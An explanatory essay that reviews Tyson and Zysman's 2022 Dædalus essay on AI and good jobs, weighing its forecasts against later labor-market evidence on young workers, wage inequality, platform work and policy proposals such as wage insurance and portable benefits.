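# "Automation, AI &amp; Work": Laura Tyson and John Zysman's 2022 essay on AI and good jobs

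## The essay, its authors and its way of analyzing work

*Automation, AI & Work* is an essay about what artificial intelligence will do to jobs in rich countries. The economist Laura D. Tyson and the political scientist John Zysman, both of the University of California, Berkeley, published it in the spring 2022 issue of *Dædalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. They based their forecast on other people's research on automation and presented no new data.

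Tyson and Zysman expect AI to leave the advanced economies with enough jobs but too few good ones. There will probably be enough jobs because the labor force in these countries is growing slowly, provided that governments and central banks keep demand high. But they think AI will prolong and perhaps intensify the effects of earlier automation, which shrank middle-wage work, kept pay growth slow for middle- and low-skill workers, and disproportionately benefited the highly educated and owners of capital. They call this a conjecture and don't think it is inevitable. Social insurance, training, taxes, collective bargaining and the choices of the firms that buy the technology can soften the effects or make them worse.

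Tyson and Zysman define a good job as one with middle-class earnings, safe working conditions, legal protections, social insurance and benefits, and a chance to build a career. A freelance programmer who finds clients through the online platform Upwork might earn a middle-class income but lack the insurance and legal protection that a good job requires. They set no thresholds, such as how much pay counts as middle-class, and they never count good jobs. Most of their evidence concerns wages and the shares of high-, middle- and low-skill occupations, which relate to the earnings part of the definition but only loosely to the rest. The definition allows a job to become good without any change in the work, as when a courier gains sick pay and accident cover, so policy has a lot of room to improve jobs.

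### Where the argument came from

Tyson chaired President Clinton's Council of Economic Advisers and directed his National Economic Council, and she had written about automation for a general audience for years before the 2022 essay. In *Intelligent Machines and Displaced Workers* (2014), a column that also ran in Gulf Times as *The new machine age needs smart policies*, she blamed machines and offshoring for the loss of well-paid middle-skill jobs. She concluded that the spread of AI's benefits would depend on the design of policies, not of machines, and the 2022 essay ends with almost the same sentence. In a 2017 column, which the Shanghai news site SHINE ran as *Labor markets in the age of automation*, she asked whether the future would be jobless or "good-jobless" and answered that it might be some of both. Two years later, in *Zukunftsmusik* (2019), an article on automation in Germany,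 she leaned toward "good-jobless".

In that article, Tyson described a German study of the years 1994 to 2014 in which each additional industrial robot per 1,000 employees eliminated two manufacturing jobs, while the service sector gained about two. Factories hired fewer young people rather than laying off existing workers, but the workers most exposed to robots earned less over time. A similar study of the United States from 1990 to 2007, by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, found that the same increase in robots eliminated three to six jobs and lowered wages by 0.25 to 0.5 percent, with no compensating growth in services. The two studies cover different years and different mixes of industry, so they cannot by themselves show whether German institutions explain the difference.

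Zysman came to the subject from the study of manufacturing. His 1987 book *Manufacturing Matters*, written with Stephen Cohen, attacked the idea of a post-industrial economy. He and Tyson both had long ties to the Berkeley Roundtable on the International Economy, a research group that she co-founded and he co-directed. His later work with Martin Kenney, a scholar of regional development, dealt with digital platforms. In *Work in an Era of Intelligent Tools and Systems*, an article for the German labor ministry, Kenney, Zysman and colleagues compared platforms to nineteenth-century factories, as a new way of organizing work. They called fears that general AI would replace human beings unfounded, and argued that any tool's effect on workers depends on how firms deploy it. The 2022 essay repeats these arguments in milder form. Tyson and Zysman had already written *Beyond Hope and Despair* (2019)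 with Kenney.

Much of the essay's groundwork was also German. Zysman was a fellow at Berlin's Weizenbaum Institute in the autumn of 2019, and that November Tyson lectured at the American Academy in Berlin on works councils, labor policy and social insurance. The Academy, the German labor ministry and the Kauffman Foundation, an American charity, supported the essay. The ministry also funded a two-year project at the Hertie School, one of the essay's partner institutions, on automation, e-commerce, platform firms and the responses of unions and employers. These ties help explain why the essay mainly contrasts the United States with Germany. A labor ministry has an obvious interest in the conclusion that labor policy matters, but Tyson had already said so in 2014, well before her Berlin research.

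### What the forecast covers

The *Dædalus* issue, *AI & Society* (2022), was the journal's first on artificial intelligence since 1988. James Manyika, the guest editor, invited the contributions and placed Tyson and Zysman's essay between those of two economists, Michael Spence and Erik Brynjolfsson. Manyika also co-wrote several of the McKinsey reports cited in Tyson and Zysman's endnotes. His introduction described large language models that could produce human-like text, images and software code from plain instructions, but Tyson and Zysman do not discuss them. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, some months after the issue came out.

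Tyson and Zysman wrote about narrow AI, meaning systems that do one kind of task and carry little of what they learn over to another. They left out artificial general intelligence, arguing that it had "no clear definition, no clear time frame" and was not yet a concern for business or policy. Their forecast covers the advanced market economies over the coming decade, to about 2032. Because even narrow AI was not yet in wide use, they took their evidence mainly from thirty years of earlier automation.

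That last choice matters most because it makes the forecast an extrapolation from robots and office software to AI. The forecast is reliable only to the extent that AI resembles them. Still, the choice is hard to fault, since there was little else to measure in 2022.

### Tasks and the three effects

Tyson and Zysman break occupations down into tasks, only some of which a machine can do. By the essay's figures, nurses spend an average of a quarter of their time on administration and data collection. If software took over all of that work, a hospital might employ fewer nurses, though not necessarily a quarter fewer, or the same number might spend more time with patients. Forecasts can differ greatly depending on whether they count occupations or tasks. Tyson had earlier cited a McKinsey estimate that existing technology could fully automate fewer than 5 percent of occupations, but at least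 30 percent of the activities in about 60 percent of them.

The essay uses three effects from Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Automation and New Tasks* (2019) to connect tasks to the demand for labor. In their example, making a shirt involves tasks such as design, spinning, weaving, dyeing, accounting and sales. Suppose a machine takes over the weaving.

- The displacement effect is the fall in demand for labor in the automated task. The factory needs fewer weavers.
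- The productivity effect is the rise in demand for labor in the tasks that people still do. Shirts become cheaper to make, output grows, and the firm needs more hours of design and sales.
- The reinstatement effect is the demand for labor that comes from new tasks, such as computerized design or new kinds of market research.

In the model behind this, Acemoglu and Restrepo line up all the tasks in an industry from N − 1 to N, with the tasks best suited to people at the top. Machines do the tasks below a threshold I, and only people can do those above it. Automation raises I. New tasks raise N, and since the line always has length one, the oldest tasks drop off the bottom. In the simplest case, where each task has a fixed share of the value of output, labor's share of income is N − I. If machines do the bottom 0.40 of the line, labor receives 60 percent of income. If another 0.05 is automated,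 labor's share falls to 55 percent, and it returns to 60 percent only if new tasks raise N by 0.05.

Automation on its own always lowers labor's share in the industry where it happens. It also lowers the total amount paid to labor unless output grows enough to make up for the smaller share. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore conclude that brilliant machines threaten workers less than what they call "so-so technologies", which are good enough to replace people but not good enough to raise productivity much. Their example is automated customer service.

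They also have an effect that Tyson and Zysman do not list. When one industry automates, activity can move to another that uses more or less labor. As American farms mechanized between 1850 and 1910, labor's share of the value of farm output fell from 33 to 17 percent. Demand for labor across the economy still rose, partly because production moved into industry, where labor's share was higher and, until at least 1890, rising.

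### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a firm automates 20 of its 100 hours of tasks. Output rises by 10 percent, so the remaining 80 hours become 88. The firm also creates 6 hours of new tasks. Overall, its demand for labor falls by 6 percent, to 94 hours.

In general, total hours are (100 − hours automated) × (1 + growth in output) + hours of new tasks. Quite small changes in the inputs reverse the answer:

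| Case | Hours automated | Growth in output | Hours in remaining tasks | Hours of new tasks | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 20 | 10% | 88 | 6 | 94 |
| Faster growth in output | 20 | 20% | 96 | 6 | 102 |
| More new tasks | 20 | 10% | 88 | 14 | 102 |
| A "so-so" technology | 20 | 2% | 81.6 | 6 | 87.6 |

The machine does the same 20 hours of work in every row. You can infer very little about employment from the number of tasks AI can do unless you also know how much output grows and how much work new tasks add. With no new tasks, output would have to grow by 25 percent to bring hours back to 100.

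Workers' share of the proceeds can also fall when hours rise. In the second row, hours rise by 2 percent and output by 20 percent. If the product's price stays the same, hourly pay would have to rise by almost 18 percent for workers to keep their old share.

The table also leaves out the order of events, which is what Tyson and Zysman care about. Displacement can be immediate, while the productivity and reinstatement effects can take years or decades. In the second row, the firm may go from 100 hours to 80 in the first year and reach 102 only in the fifteenth. An economist who compares the two end points sees a small gain, but misses the weaver who lost a job at fifty in the first year, spent time unemployed and probably ended up with a lower wage. The new hours may also be in a different town and require different skills. Tyson and Zysman accept that automation, productivity, employment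 and wages rise together in the long run, but they call the long run an "ill-defined concept", and their argument for policy rests largely on what happens to people in the meantime.

Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated the three effects for the United States, measuring labor demand by the total wages that private employers paid per head of population. From 1947 to 1987, displacement reduced labor demand by 0.48 percent a year and reinstatement added 0.47 percent, so the two nearly canceled and pay grew along with productivity. From 1987 to 2017, the net shift of tasks toward machines reduced labor demand by 0.35 percent a year, or about 10 percent in all, and the productivity effect weakened from 2.4 to 1.54 percent a year. Tyson and Zysman rely on this line of research when they write that displacement has sped up over thirty years while the offsetting benefits have been disappointing.

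Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated displacement and reinstatement indirectly, without observing tasks moving between people and machines. They took the change in each industry's labor share, subtracted what changes in wages and the cost of capital could explain, and called the remainder displacement if it was negative and reinstatement if it was positive. Anything else that lowers labor's share, such as weaker unions, could also affect that remainder. They checked the results against separate measures of automation and new tasks, which makes the estimates more credible, but I trust the direction of the change after 1987 more than the exact figures.

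### Routine-biased technological change

The three effects do not determine which tasks machines take over. Tyson and Zysman explain this with routine-biased technological change (RBTC), in which automation replaces people in routine tasks and raises the demand for them in nonroutine ones. The distinction depends on how predictable the work is, whether it is physical or mental. Their examples are car production and bookkeeping, which both take place in structured, predictable settings. On an assembly line, the same part reaches a robot in the same position every time, and bookkeeping follows fixed rules. A plumber also does physical work, but in a different house each day, and the essay lists plumbing among the jobs that AI cannot yet do.

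RBTC and the three effects come from different strands of economics. In *The Labor Market Impacts of Technological Change*, a review from the same spring, Autor (2022) distinguished four ways economists had thought about digital technology and inequality over four decades. The essay combines two of them, the task polarization model and the race between automation and reinstatement. Autor called the fourth and latest the era of AI uncertainty. Tyson and Zysman acknowledged the uncertainty but assumed that AI would continue the earlier pattern, describing it as RBTC "on steroids". That assumption allowed them to use thirty years of evidence about robots and office software to forecast the effects of AI.

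## How AI was expected to change jobs and wages, and what has happened

### Why "RBTC on steroids"

Tyson and Zysman called AI RBTC "on steroids" for two reasons. AI makes robots more capable, so they can take over physical tasks in factories and warehouses, including some that are not routine. It also takes over mental tasks, mostly routine ones but increasingly others too. In 2022 they thought AI could already handle customer support, basic office support and insurance underwriting, as well as assembly-line inspection and fruit harvesting. Most of these tasks generate plenty of data and require little social contact.

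Besides plumbing and construction, Tyson and Zysman listed other work that AI could not yet do. Teachers, care workers, physical therapists and hairdressers rely on social skills, while managers and artists need general intelligence to deal with problems that don't repeat. In many professions they expected people to work with AI. For example, AI would analyze a doctor's data and the doctor would deal with the patient. They thought the people in these partnerships would usually need a lot of education or technical training.

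The label fits robots better than software. Earlier automation raised demand for educated people, but a technology that also replaces people in nonroutine mental work may hurt quite different workers.

### From lost tasks to inequality

In Tyson and Zysman's forecast, machines displace people from routine tasks. Many routine jobs paid middling wages, so the middle of the labor market shrinks and employment polarizes. Pay then stagnates or falls for workers whose skills the machines replace, and rises for those whose skills the machines complement, who tend to have degrees or rigorous training. Overall pay grows more slowly than productivity, partly because employers have more bargaining power than workers. Labor's share of national income falls and capital's share rises. Since the richest households own most of the capital, incomes become more unequal.

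Two of these steps, pay lagging productivity and labor's share falling, are the same thing if pay means average pay and if pay and output are measured with the same prices. Labor's share is average hourly pay divided by output per hour, so if output per hour grows by 2 percent a year and average pay by 1 percent, a labor share of 60 percent will fall to about 54 percent after ten years. The median worker's pay can lag even when labor's share is steady, if the highest earners get most of the gains.

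Tyson and Zysman say that wages polarized less than employment. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries whose statistics they use, found that wages had not polarized at all. The gap between top wages and the rest grew, while the gap between middle and low wages grew or stayed the same.

Besides automation, Tyson and Zysman blame globalization, outsourcing, weaker unions and the power of large employers to set wages, and for the United States they add a falling real minimum wage. Some of these causes depend on automation, since digital networks made it easier to move routine jobs to low-wage countries. But workers in Germany, Sweden, Canada and Denmark fared much better under the same technological pressures. Automation therefore can't explain the differences between countries, and Tyson and Zysman don't estimate how much of the common trend automation explains.

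### Who runs short of good jobs

In an endnote, Tyson and Zysman report that the share of middle-skill occupations across OECD countries fell by "11 percent" between the mid-1990s and the late 2010s, while high-skill occupations grew by 9 percent and low-skill ones by 3 percent. Their source, the OECD's *What is happening to middle-skill workers?*, gives these figures as percentage points of total employment. Middle-skill occupations started with a 42 percent share, so a fall of 11 points means they lost about a quarter of it, rather than 11 percent.

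| Occupations | Share of jobs, 1994–96 | Share of jobs, 2016–18 | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-skill | 35% | 43% | +9 points |
| Middle-skill | 42% | 32% | −11 points |
| Low-skill | 24% | 27% | +3 points |

The shares are rounded, so they don't exactly match the changes. "Skill" here means the average wage of an occupation, whatever the worker's education.

These figures appear to conflict with the essay's argument that good jobs are scarce. High-skill occupations account for nine of the twelve points gained, and the number of middle-skill jobs held broadly steady while the other groups grew. If most of the growth is in well-paid work, who faces a shortage of good jobs?

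The shift away from middle-skill jobs mostly affected people without degrees. In the mid-1990s more than 90 percent of middle-skill workers had no degree. The OECD found that young people without degrees had since become less likely to start in a middle-skill job and more likely to start in a low-skill one. The largest increases in low-skill work were among men and women who had finished secondary school but gone no further. In most countries this group also became less likely to hold a high-skill job, but in Sweden, Germany, Norway and Denmark it became more likely to.

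The OECD also found that middle-skill employment shrank mainly because fewer young people entered it. Among Europeans born before 1970, 32.8 percent worked in middle-skill occupations at ages 25 to 29, compared with 26.5 percent of those born later. Except during the financial crisis, workers did not leave middle-skill jobs at a faster rate than before.

So the essay's claim about scarcity holds for a large group of workers, at least before AI. Even for the workers who gained, the OECD's categories do not measure social insurance or job security, which are also part of the essay's definition of a good job.

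### Polarization gave way to upgrading

For the decade to 2032, Tyson and Zysman forecast growth in health care, education, technology and the arts, and decline in office support, production and warehousing. They expected high-wage occupations to grow and both low- and middle-wage ones to shrink, "further polarizing the labor market". But economists call this pattern skill upgrading, since polarization requires growth in low-wage as well as high-wage occupations.

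Skill upgrading was already under way in the United States, so the forecast was right about the direction of change, though it used the wrong name for it. Deming, Ong and Summers (2024), in *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market*, sorted American jobs by average pay and found strong polarization from 2000 to 2010, weaker polarization until 2016, and none after that. Between 2016 and 2022, the shares of low-paid and middle-paid jobs each fell by about 2 percentage points, and the share of high-paid jobs rose by slightly more than 4.

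AI probably had little to do with most of this, since the data end in the year ChatGPT came out. Low-paid service work, such as cleaning and food preparation, stopped growing in the early 2010s, which Deming and colleagues attribute mainly to rising wages and a shortage of workers. They also measured how much the mix of occupations changed in each decade since 1880, and found that it changed least from 1990 to 2017. That seems to conflict with the essay's claim that displacement had intensified over thirty years. But their measure uses about twenty broad groups of occupations, so it misses changes in the tasks within a job.

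The essay's forecasts for particular industries have a mixed record. In manufacturing, Tyson and Zysman expected further job losses, but smaller ones than in the previous thirty years. Robots had already taken over many shop-floor tasks, and they expected AI mainly to make those robots work better. They therefore saw little added risk for shop-floor workers and more for people doing routine mental work in back offices. Back-office work was already declining. Office and administrative support fell by 12 percent as a share of American jobs in the decade before 2012, and by 22 percent between 2012 and 2022.

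Tyson and Zysman expected total retail employment to keep falling as shopping moved online. Deming and colleagues counted 850,000 fewer retail sales workers in 2023 than in 2013, while the whole economy added more than 19 million jobs. Tyson and Zysman also expected fewer drivers, packers and shelf stockers, but online retail increased the number of delivery drivers, stockers and order fillers. They overestimated how quickly machines would take over this work, or underestimated how much people would order online.

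Tyson and Zysman predicted more demand for people in retail customer service, though they had earlier listed customer support among the tasks AI could already do. Both can be true if sales grow fast enough, but they don't make that argument.

Tyson and Zysman predicted that health care jobs would grow at every level, from orderlies to physicians, and that AI would take over administration. In the American data, every group of low-paid service jobs except health support, which includes home health aides, had fallen back to roughly its level of twenty years earlier.

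### Young workers since ChatGPT

The best-known test of what happened next is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026), in which Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used records from the payroll company ADP to follow between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at American firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a large language model could speed up or take over, split the occupations into five equal groups, and compared workers of different ages within each group.

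Total employment at these firms rose by about 6 percent between November 2022 and June 2026. It rose by about 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations, a mild slowdown at most. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. Older workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap.

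The original version, from August 2025, became known for reporting a 13 percent decline. That figure came from a statistical model that adjusted for shocks to individual firms, so it is not comparable with the 19 percent gap in June 2026, which comes from a simpler measure. On that simpler measure, the gap was 15 percent in July 2025.

The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. It was widest in occupations where people mostly used AI to automate tasks, judging by records of conversations with Anthropic's model Claude. Base pay hardly changed with exposure to AI, though the data exclude bonuses and equity, which matter most in high-paid occupations.

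Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap, and they report several results that count against it:

- Exposed occupations employ more graduates. After an adjustment for education, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths shrinks from 18 percentage points to 9, and in a second sample from 19 to a statistically insignificant 6.
- Exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic and were already slipping before ChatGPT. By late 2022 they were back at roughly their 2018–19 position relative to other jobs, so a return to normal can't account for the decline since then.
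- In a large Census Bureau survey, the gap for 2022 to 2024 was only about 2 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero, against 13 in the payroll data.

The survey result is the most serious of these, but the two sources nearly agree in professional, information and financial services, with gaps of 21 and 23 points. They differ in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows exposed young workers making gains. Young people may be moving from banks and software firms to hospitals and government offices. Changes in how the Census Bureau weighted its 2024 survey could also explain some of the difference.

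Other studies find little effect overall. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no spike in recent graduates' unemployment from June to August 2026 compared with earlier summers, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. They found the same when they counted people who wanted a job but had stopped looking. The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research center, also found no clear link between AI use and employment in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

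These findings are compatible with the payroll data, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now works in a less exposed occupation is not unemployed. At the ADP firms, growth in less exposed jobs offset most of the losses, and total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only 2 percent. Unemployment figures are a poor guide to whether young people are finding good jobs, which was Tyson and Zysman's concern.

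Other studies comparing occupations also find a slowdown in hiring. In *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, Kaymak (2026) found that American unemployment had risen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, especially among the young. People in those occupations were taking longer to find work but were not losing jobs any faster. In *Generative AI*, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that permanent hires of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations, but total employment at firms that used AI heavily did not differ significantly from that at other firms.

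So far, the evidence supports the essay's prediction that there would be enough jobs. It also suggests that entry-level work in occupations exposed to AI is getting harder to find, though it is still uncertain how much of this is due to AI. As with the decline of middle-skill jobs, the people harmed are those trying to enter these occupations, but this time many of them have degrees.

### The work that was supposed to be safe

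Software development is one of the occupations where young workers have lost ground, and RBTC would not have predicted that. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson explain why automation is no longer limited to routine tasks. A conventional program needs explicit instructions, so computers could take over only tasks that people could write down as rules, such as routine ones. AI learns from examples, so it can pick up skills that nobody knows how to write down as rules.

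General-purpose AI agents now do nonroutine mental work that Tyson and Zysman thought out of reach, including software development, research and analysis. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a benchmark of economically valuable tasks on which AI matched or beat industry professionals nearly half the time by 2025. AI has improved a great deal since then. Jason Furman, who like Tyson once chaired the Council of Economic Advisers, estimated that a team of about ten people with AI could handle much of the council's analytical work.

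The essay's list of safe jobs has held up better for physical work. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, had a language model score 19,000 work tasks on features that should make them easy or hard to automate, such as how much training data exists and how much the task depends on unwritten know-how. Management, science and engineering were the most exposed occupations, and maintenance, agriculture and construction were the least, so plumbers still look safe but managers no longer do. Teachers and doctors are in between, since AI can do much of their analysis but not the parts of the job that require them to be physically present.

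Exposure to AI does not necessarily mean job loss, and experience still seems to protect workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of mid-career and senior workers grew faster in occupations that depend on knowledge gained through practice. Entry-level employment grew more slowly in occupations that depend on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, although this second pattern fades when they adjust for education. If it holds up, whether a job's knowledge is written down may predict AI's effects better than whether its tasks are routine.

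This puts the wage forecast in more doubt than the jobs forecast. Tyson and Zysman expected education to keep protecting workers, which was consistent with the historical evidence. Liu and colleagues found that technology consistently raised demand for better-educated and better-paid occupations throughout the twentieth century (summarized in Lewis 2025, *Real Work*). AI is the first major technology in a long time that might do the opposite.

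### Autor's case for a reversal

The economist David Autor has argued since 2024 that AI could reverse the polarization of wages. He reasons that much well-paid work consists of judgments that only a few people have the training to make. If AI helps more people make those judgments, middle-wage workers could do work now limited to an elite.

In *How Is AI Shaping the Future of Work?*, an interview with Issues in Science and Technology, Autor's main example was health care, where better tools could let nurses, aides and X-ray technicians do more skilled work. Tyson and Zysman also wrote about nurses, but they thought working with AI would usually require more education, while Autor thinks it could require less.

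Autor and Thompson tested the underlying idea on 303 American occupations from 1980 to 2018. Accounting clerks and inventory clerks both did routine work that computers could take over. Software removed the simpler parts of the accounting clerk's job, such as filing and basic arithmetic. Fewer people could do what was left, so wages rose 39 percent and employment fell 32 percent. Software removed the harder parts of the inventory clerk's job, such as tracking stock and working out prices. More people could do what was left, so employment grew 175 percent and wages fell 13 percent.

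This undermines a step in the essay's argument, because losing tasks to a machine doesn't by itself lower a worker's wage. The result also depends on which tasks are left. It also means that opening up a profession can hurt the people already in it. If nurses can do more of what doctors do, nurses may gain and doctors may earn less. Autor and Thompson don't predict which way AI will go, and they expect some of both. Autor told his interviewer that he worried less about a shortage of jobs than about people's expertise losing its value, as has happened to taxi drivers who knew the streets and is happening to translators.

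Early experiments gave the idea some support. Deming and colleagues cite three studies, of writing, customer service and programming, in which AI helped the less productive workers most. But Schaal describes a trial with Kenyan entrepreneurs in which an AI adviser improved the results of strong performers and worsened those of weak ones. The entrepreneurs had to choose which problems to take to the adviser, and the weaker ones may have chosen harder problems.

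American wage inequality narrowed after the pandemic. According to Schaal, Autor and two colleagues found that about a third of the increase of the previous four decades could be undone in three years. The narrowing was caused by a shortage of workers, unrelated to AI, that raised pay at the bottom. Tyson and Zysman had expected shortages to raise wages in jobs that AI could not do, so the narrowing fits that part of their essay but goes against its main forecast on inequality.

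The payroll data are less encouraging for Autor's idea that AI could open up skilled work. If that were happening, you would expect firms to hire more beginners in exposed occupations, but they have hired fewer. A tool that makes junior employees almost as good as senior ones does little for people who aren't hired. Still, less than four years of data on existing occupations isn't enough to settle the question, and in health care the change would also require new rules on what nurses and technicians may do. Autor thinks the American government could push for those rules because it pays for at least half of the country's health care.

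## Job quality, platform work and the policies the essay proposes

Tyson and Zysman treat the quality of jobs as a separate problem from their number, because a job can survive automation and still get worse. Plumbing is on their list of work that AI cannot do, but a plumber who leaves a firm's payroll to find customers through an app may lose sick pay, accident insurance and a steady income. The number of jobs in employment statistics would not change. Governments can keep that number up by keeping demand high, but that does not determine who pays when a courier is injured.

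Tyson and Zysman's three effects of automation explain how much labor firms want, but explain little about the terms on which firms hire it. So they also analyze digital platforms, which they expect AI to help expand. A platform collects data on its users, and AI uses the data to make better predictions, which attract more users and therefore bring in more data.

### Three kinds of platform

Platforms that sell goods, such as Amazon and Netflix, change which tasks people do and where. When someone orders shoes online, shop assistants have less work, and warehouse staff and drivers have more. Some of these workers have ordinary employment contracts, so working for a platform company doesn't in itself make a job insecure.

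Platforms that sell labor, such as Upwork, Lyft and TaskRabbit, also change the contract. Their software matches a worker with a client, usually for a single project, and the worker may have many clients. The work includes accounting, programming, electrical repairs, driving, care and the "ghost work" of people who supply much of the human intelligence behind AI software. Tyson and Zysman see the worst problems in platform work: low and unstable incomes, little social insurance or training, safety risks and almost no bargaining rights.

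Platforms that rent out assets, such as Airbnb and the carpooling service BlaBlaCar, let people earn money from a spare room or an empty car seat. Part of that income is a return on property, so people who own nothing to rent out can't earn it. Hosts may also handle the bookings and cleaning that a hotel would pay employees to do.

### How many people do this work?

Tyson and Zysman say that 25–31 percent of the working-age population in the advanced economies does nonstandard work, which includes independent contracting, temporary and on-call work, and part-time work. But their endnote for this figure cites Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman's *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?* (2020), which is about remote work, so the citation looks like a mistake.

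The range probably comes from a 2016 McKinsey survey of six countries, with national estimates from about a quarter to just under a third. The Gig Economy Data Hub explains in *Independent Work* that the survey counted people who rent out property online and used an online panel, a method that tends to include too few people on low incomes. If this is the source, the figure measures independent work, which is not the same as nonstandard employment. Tyson and Zysman add that more than half of the people involved use the work to supplement other income, so the figure doesn't mean that a quarter of adults depend on insecure jobs.

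Tyson and Zysman put platform work at only 1–3 percent of total employment, though it is growing quickly. Their figure for nonstandard work is a share of the working-age population, so the two aren't directly comparable. If three quarters of working-age people have jobs, platform work accounts for 0.75–2.25 percent of the working-age population, or roughly 2–9 percent of nonstandard work. A policy that covered only platforms would therefore miss most people in nonstandard work.

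European estimates are much higher. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, give 43 million people in the European Union, which would be about a fifth of everyone employed there. *A window of opportunity at risk*, an article on German platform law, gives more than 28 million. The estimates probably differ mainly in how often someone has to work through an app to be counted.

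### Do German institutions explain the difference?

Tyson and Zysman's main evidence that institutions matter is the contrast between Germany and the United States, where income inequality rose more than in any other advanced economy as unions weakened and the real minimum wage fell. They credit Germany's better results to collective bargaining, works councils, training, social insurance and a national minimum wage. A firm's employees elect its works council, which management must consult about many changes to how people work.

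German institutions may have protected jobs better than pay. According to Tyson, existing workers in the German robot study seem to have accepted new tasks and slower wage growth in return for stable jobs. Managers and skilled technicians earned more because of robots, but labor's share of income fell in the affected regions.

A comparison of two countries can't isolate the effect of institutions. By Tyson's figures, manufacturing's share of employment was twice as large in Germany as in the United States, so the same technology affected a different mix of jobs. Unions also declined in both countries. When she wrote in 2019, about 17 percent of German workers belonged to a union, against 10.5 percent of Americans, although German agreements also cover many nonmembers. Germany had no national minimum wage until 2015, so a minimum wage can't explain earlier differences.

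German wage inequality also rose for much of this period. *Workplace Heterogeneity and the Rise of West German Wage Inequality* (2013), by David Card, Jörg Heining and Patrick Kline, found a substantial increase between 1985 and 2009. Inequality fell in the following decade, and Mario Bossler and Thorsten Schank attributed about half of that decline to the new minimum wage in *Wage Inequality in Germany after the Minimum Wage Introduction* (2023). Their study is better evidence for the essay's claim than the contrast with the United States because it follows one country through a change in its law.

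### Training and help between jobs

Tyson and Zysman propose three groups of policies: training and help with changing jobs, benefits and legal protection for all workers, and income support for low earners. The essay lists these policies in a single paragraph, without costs or an order of priority.

Training addresses the problem that new jobs often require skills displaced workers don't have. The essay gives no evidence that retraining works, but Tyson's 2019 article has some. She argued that people with children and mortgages need courses that last weeks or months, along with money to live on while they study. She also reported that Germany's training vouchers raised a worker's chance of employment by two percentage points. The vouchers may be worth the money, but their effect is small compared with large-scale displacement.

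The workers most at risk are also the least likely to take part in training. Germany, which the essay presents as a model, had the widest gap in participation between high- and low-skilled adults in the OECD, at about 50 percentage points. The gap was 43 points in the United States, which the essay criticizes.

Some critics would spend less on such programs. Solon and Gramm, in *Government Won't Help AI Job Transition*, argue that earlier American efforts did little for people changing jobs and raised costs for society. The German vouchers did help, but only slightly, so the objection deserves an answer.

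American help for displaced workers depends heavily on unemployment insurance, which lasts up to 26 weeks in most states. In May, Casselman (2026) reported in *Congress Is Doing Little to Prepare for Potential A.I. Job Losses* that labor experts doubted this insurance would cover many of the people most at risk from AI. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* found that claims in 2026 had not risen along with unemployment. One possible reason is that firms have mostly cut hiring in exposed occupations instead of dismissing people. Benefits depend on past wages, so a graduate who never gets a first job usually can't claim them.

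People who lose a job in the United States can also lose their health insurance. The economist Edwards (2026) calls this the main obstacle to helping the long-term unemployed, because people who keep their old employer's plan must pay the employer's share as well as their own.

Third Way's *AI Disruption Plan* proposes a national minimum level of unemployment benefit, wider eligibility and support that expands automatically when layoffs rise. It also proposes federal wage insurance. If a worker lost a job that paid $30 an hour and took one at $22, insurance that covered half the loss would add $4 an hour for a limited time. A minimum wage wouldn't help that worker. The essay doesn't mention wage insurance, though it suits the people Tyson and Zysman worry about most.

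Germany's *Kurzarbeit*, or short-time work, works differently from wage insurance, although AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* uses it as an example. When a firm cuts its employees' hours, the state replaces part of their lost pay so that the firm can keep them until business recovers. This helps in a recession but does little for workers whose jobs have been permanently automated.

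The American proposals differ in how far they would go. Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* (2026) favors targeted measures over sweeping intervention because AI's effects will be uneven. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026) calls for helping workers now despite uncertainty. Some of the costs missing from the essay are starting to appear in proposals such as Litan's *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* (2026).

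### Benefits that follow the worker

In most rich countries, sick pay, unemployment insurance and protection from dismissal come with a standard employment contract, which most platform workers lack. Retraining doesn't solve this problem for workers such as couriers. Governments can either treat more platform workers as employees or provide protections that don't depend on employee status.

Tyson and Zysman cite Britain's "worker" category, which falls between employee and self-employed, as a recent measure for gig workers, although it has been in British law since 1996. They also suggest portable benefits, which workers would build up in proportion to the time they work for each company.

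Suppose a full-time job of 40 hours a week comes with benefits worth $200 a week and 20 days of paid leave a year. A courier works 20 hours a week for a delivery app and 12 for a ride-hailing app:

| Platform | Hours a week | Share of full time | Weekly contribution | Paid leave a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery app | 20 | 50% | $100 | 10 days |
| Ride-hailing app | 12 | 30% | $60 | 6 days |
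| Total | 32 | 80% | $160 | 16 days |

If each company had to provide benefits only to people who worked at least 30 hours a week for it, the courier would get none from either. Under the portable scheme, the contributions go into one account, which the courier keeps after changing apps.

The result depends on what counts as working time, which the essay doesn't define. If the courier spends a quarter of those 32 hours waiting for orders and the platforms don't count waiting, the contribution falls to $120. Some benefits are also hard to divide. If health insurance costs the full $200, someone has to pay whatever the contribution doesn't cover.

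Tyson noted in 2019 that employees could carry social protections from one EU country to another, but were not assured of keeping them when they changed employers within a country or became self-employed.

### The EU platform work directive

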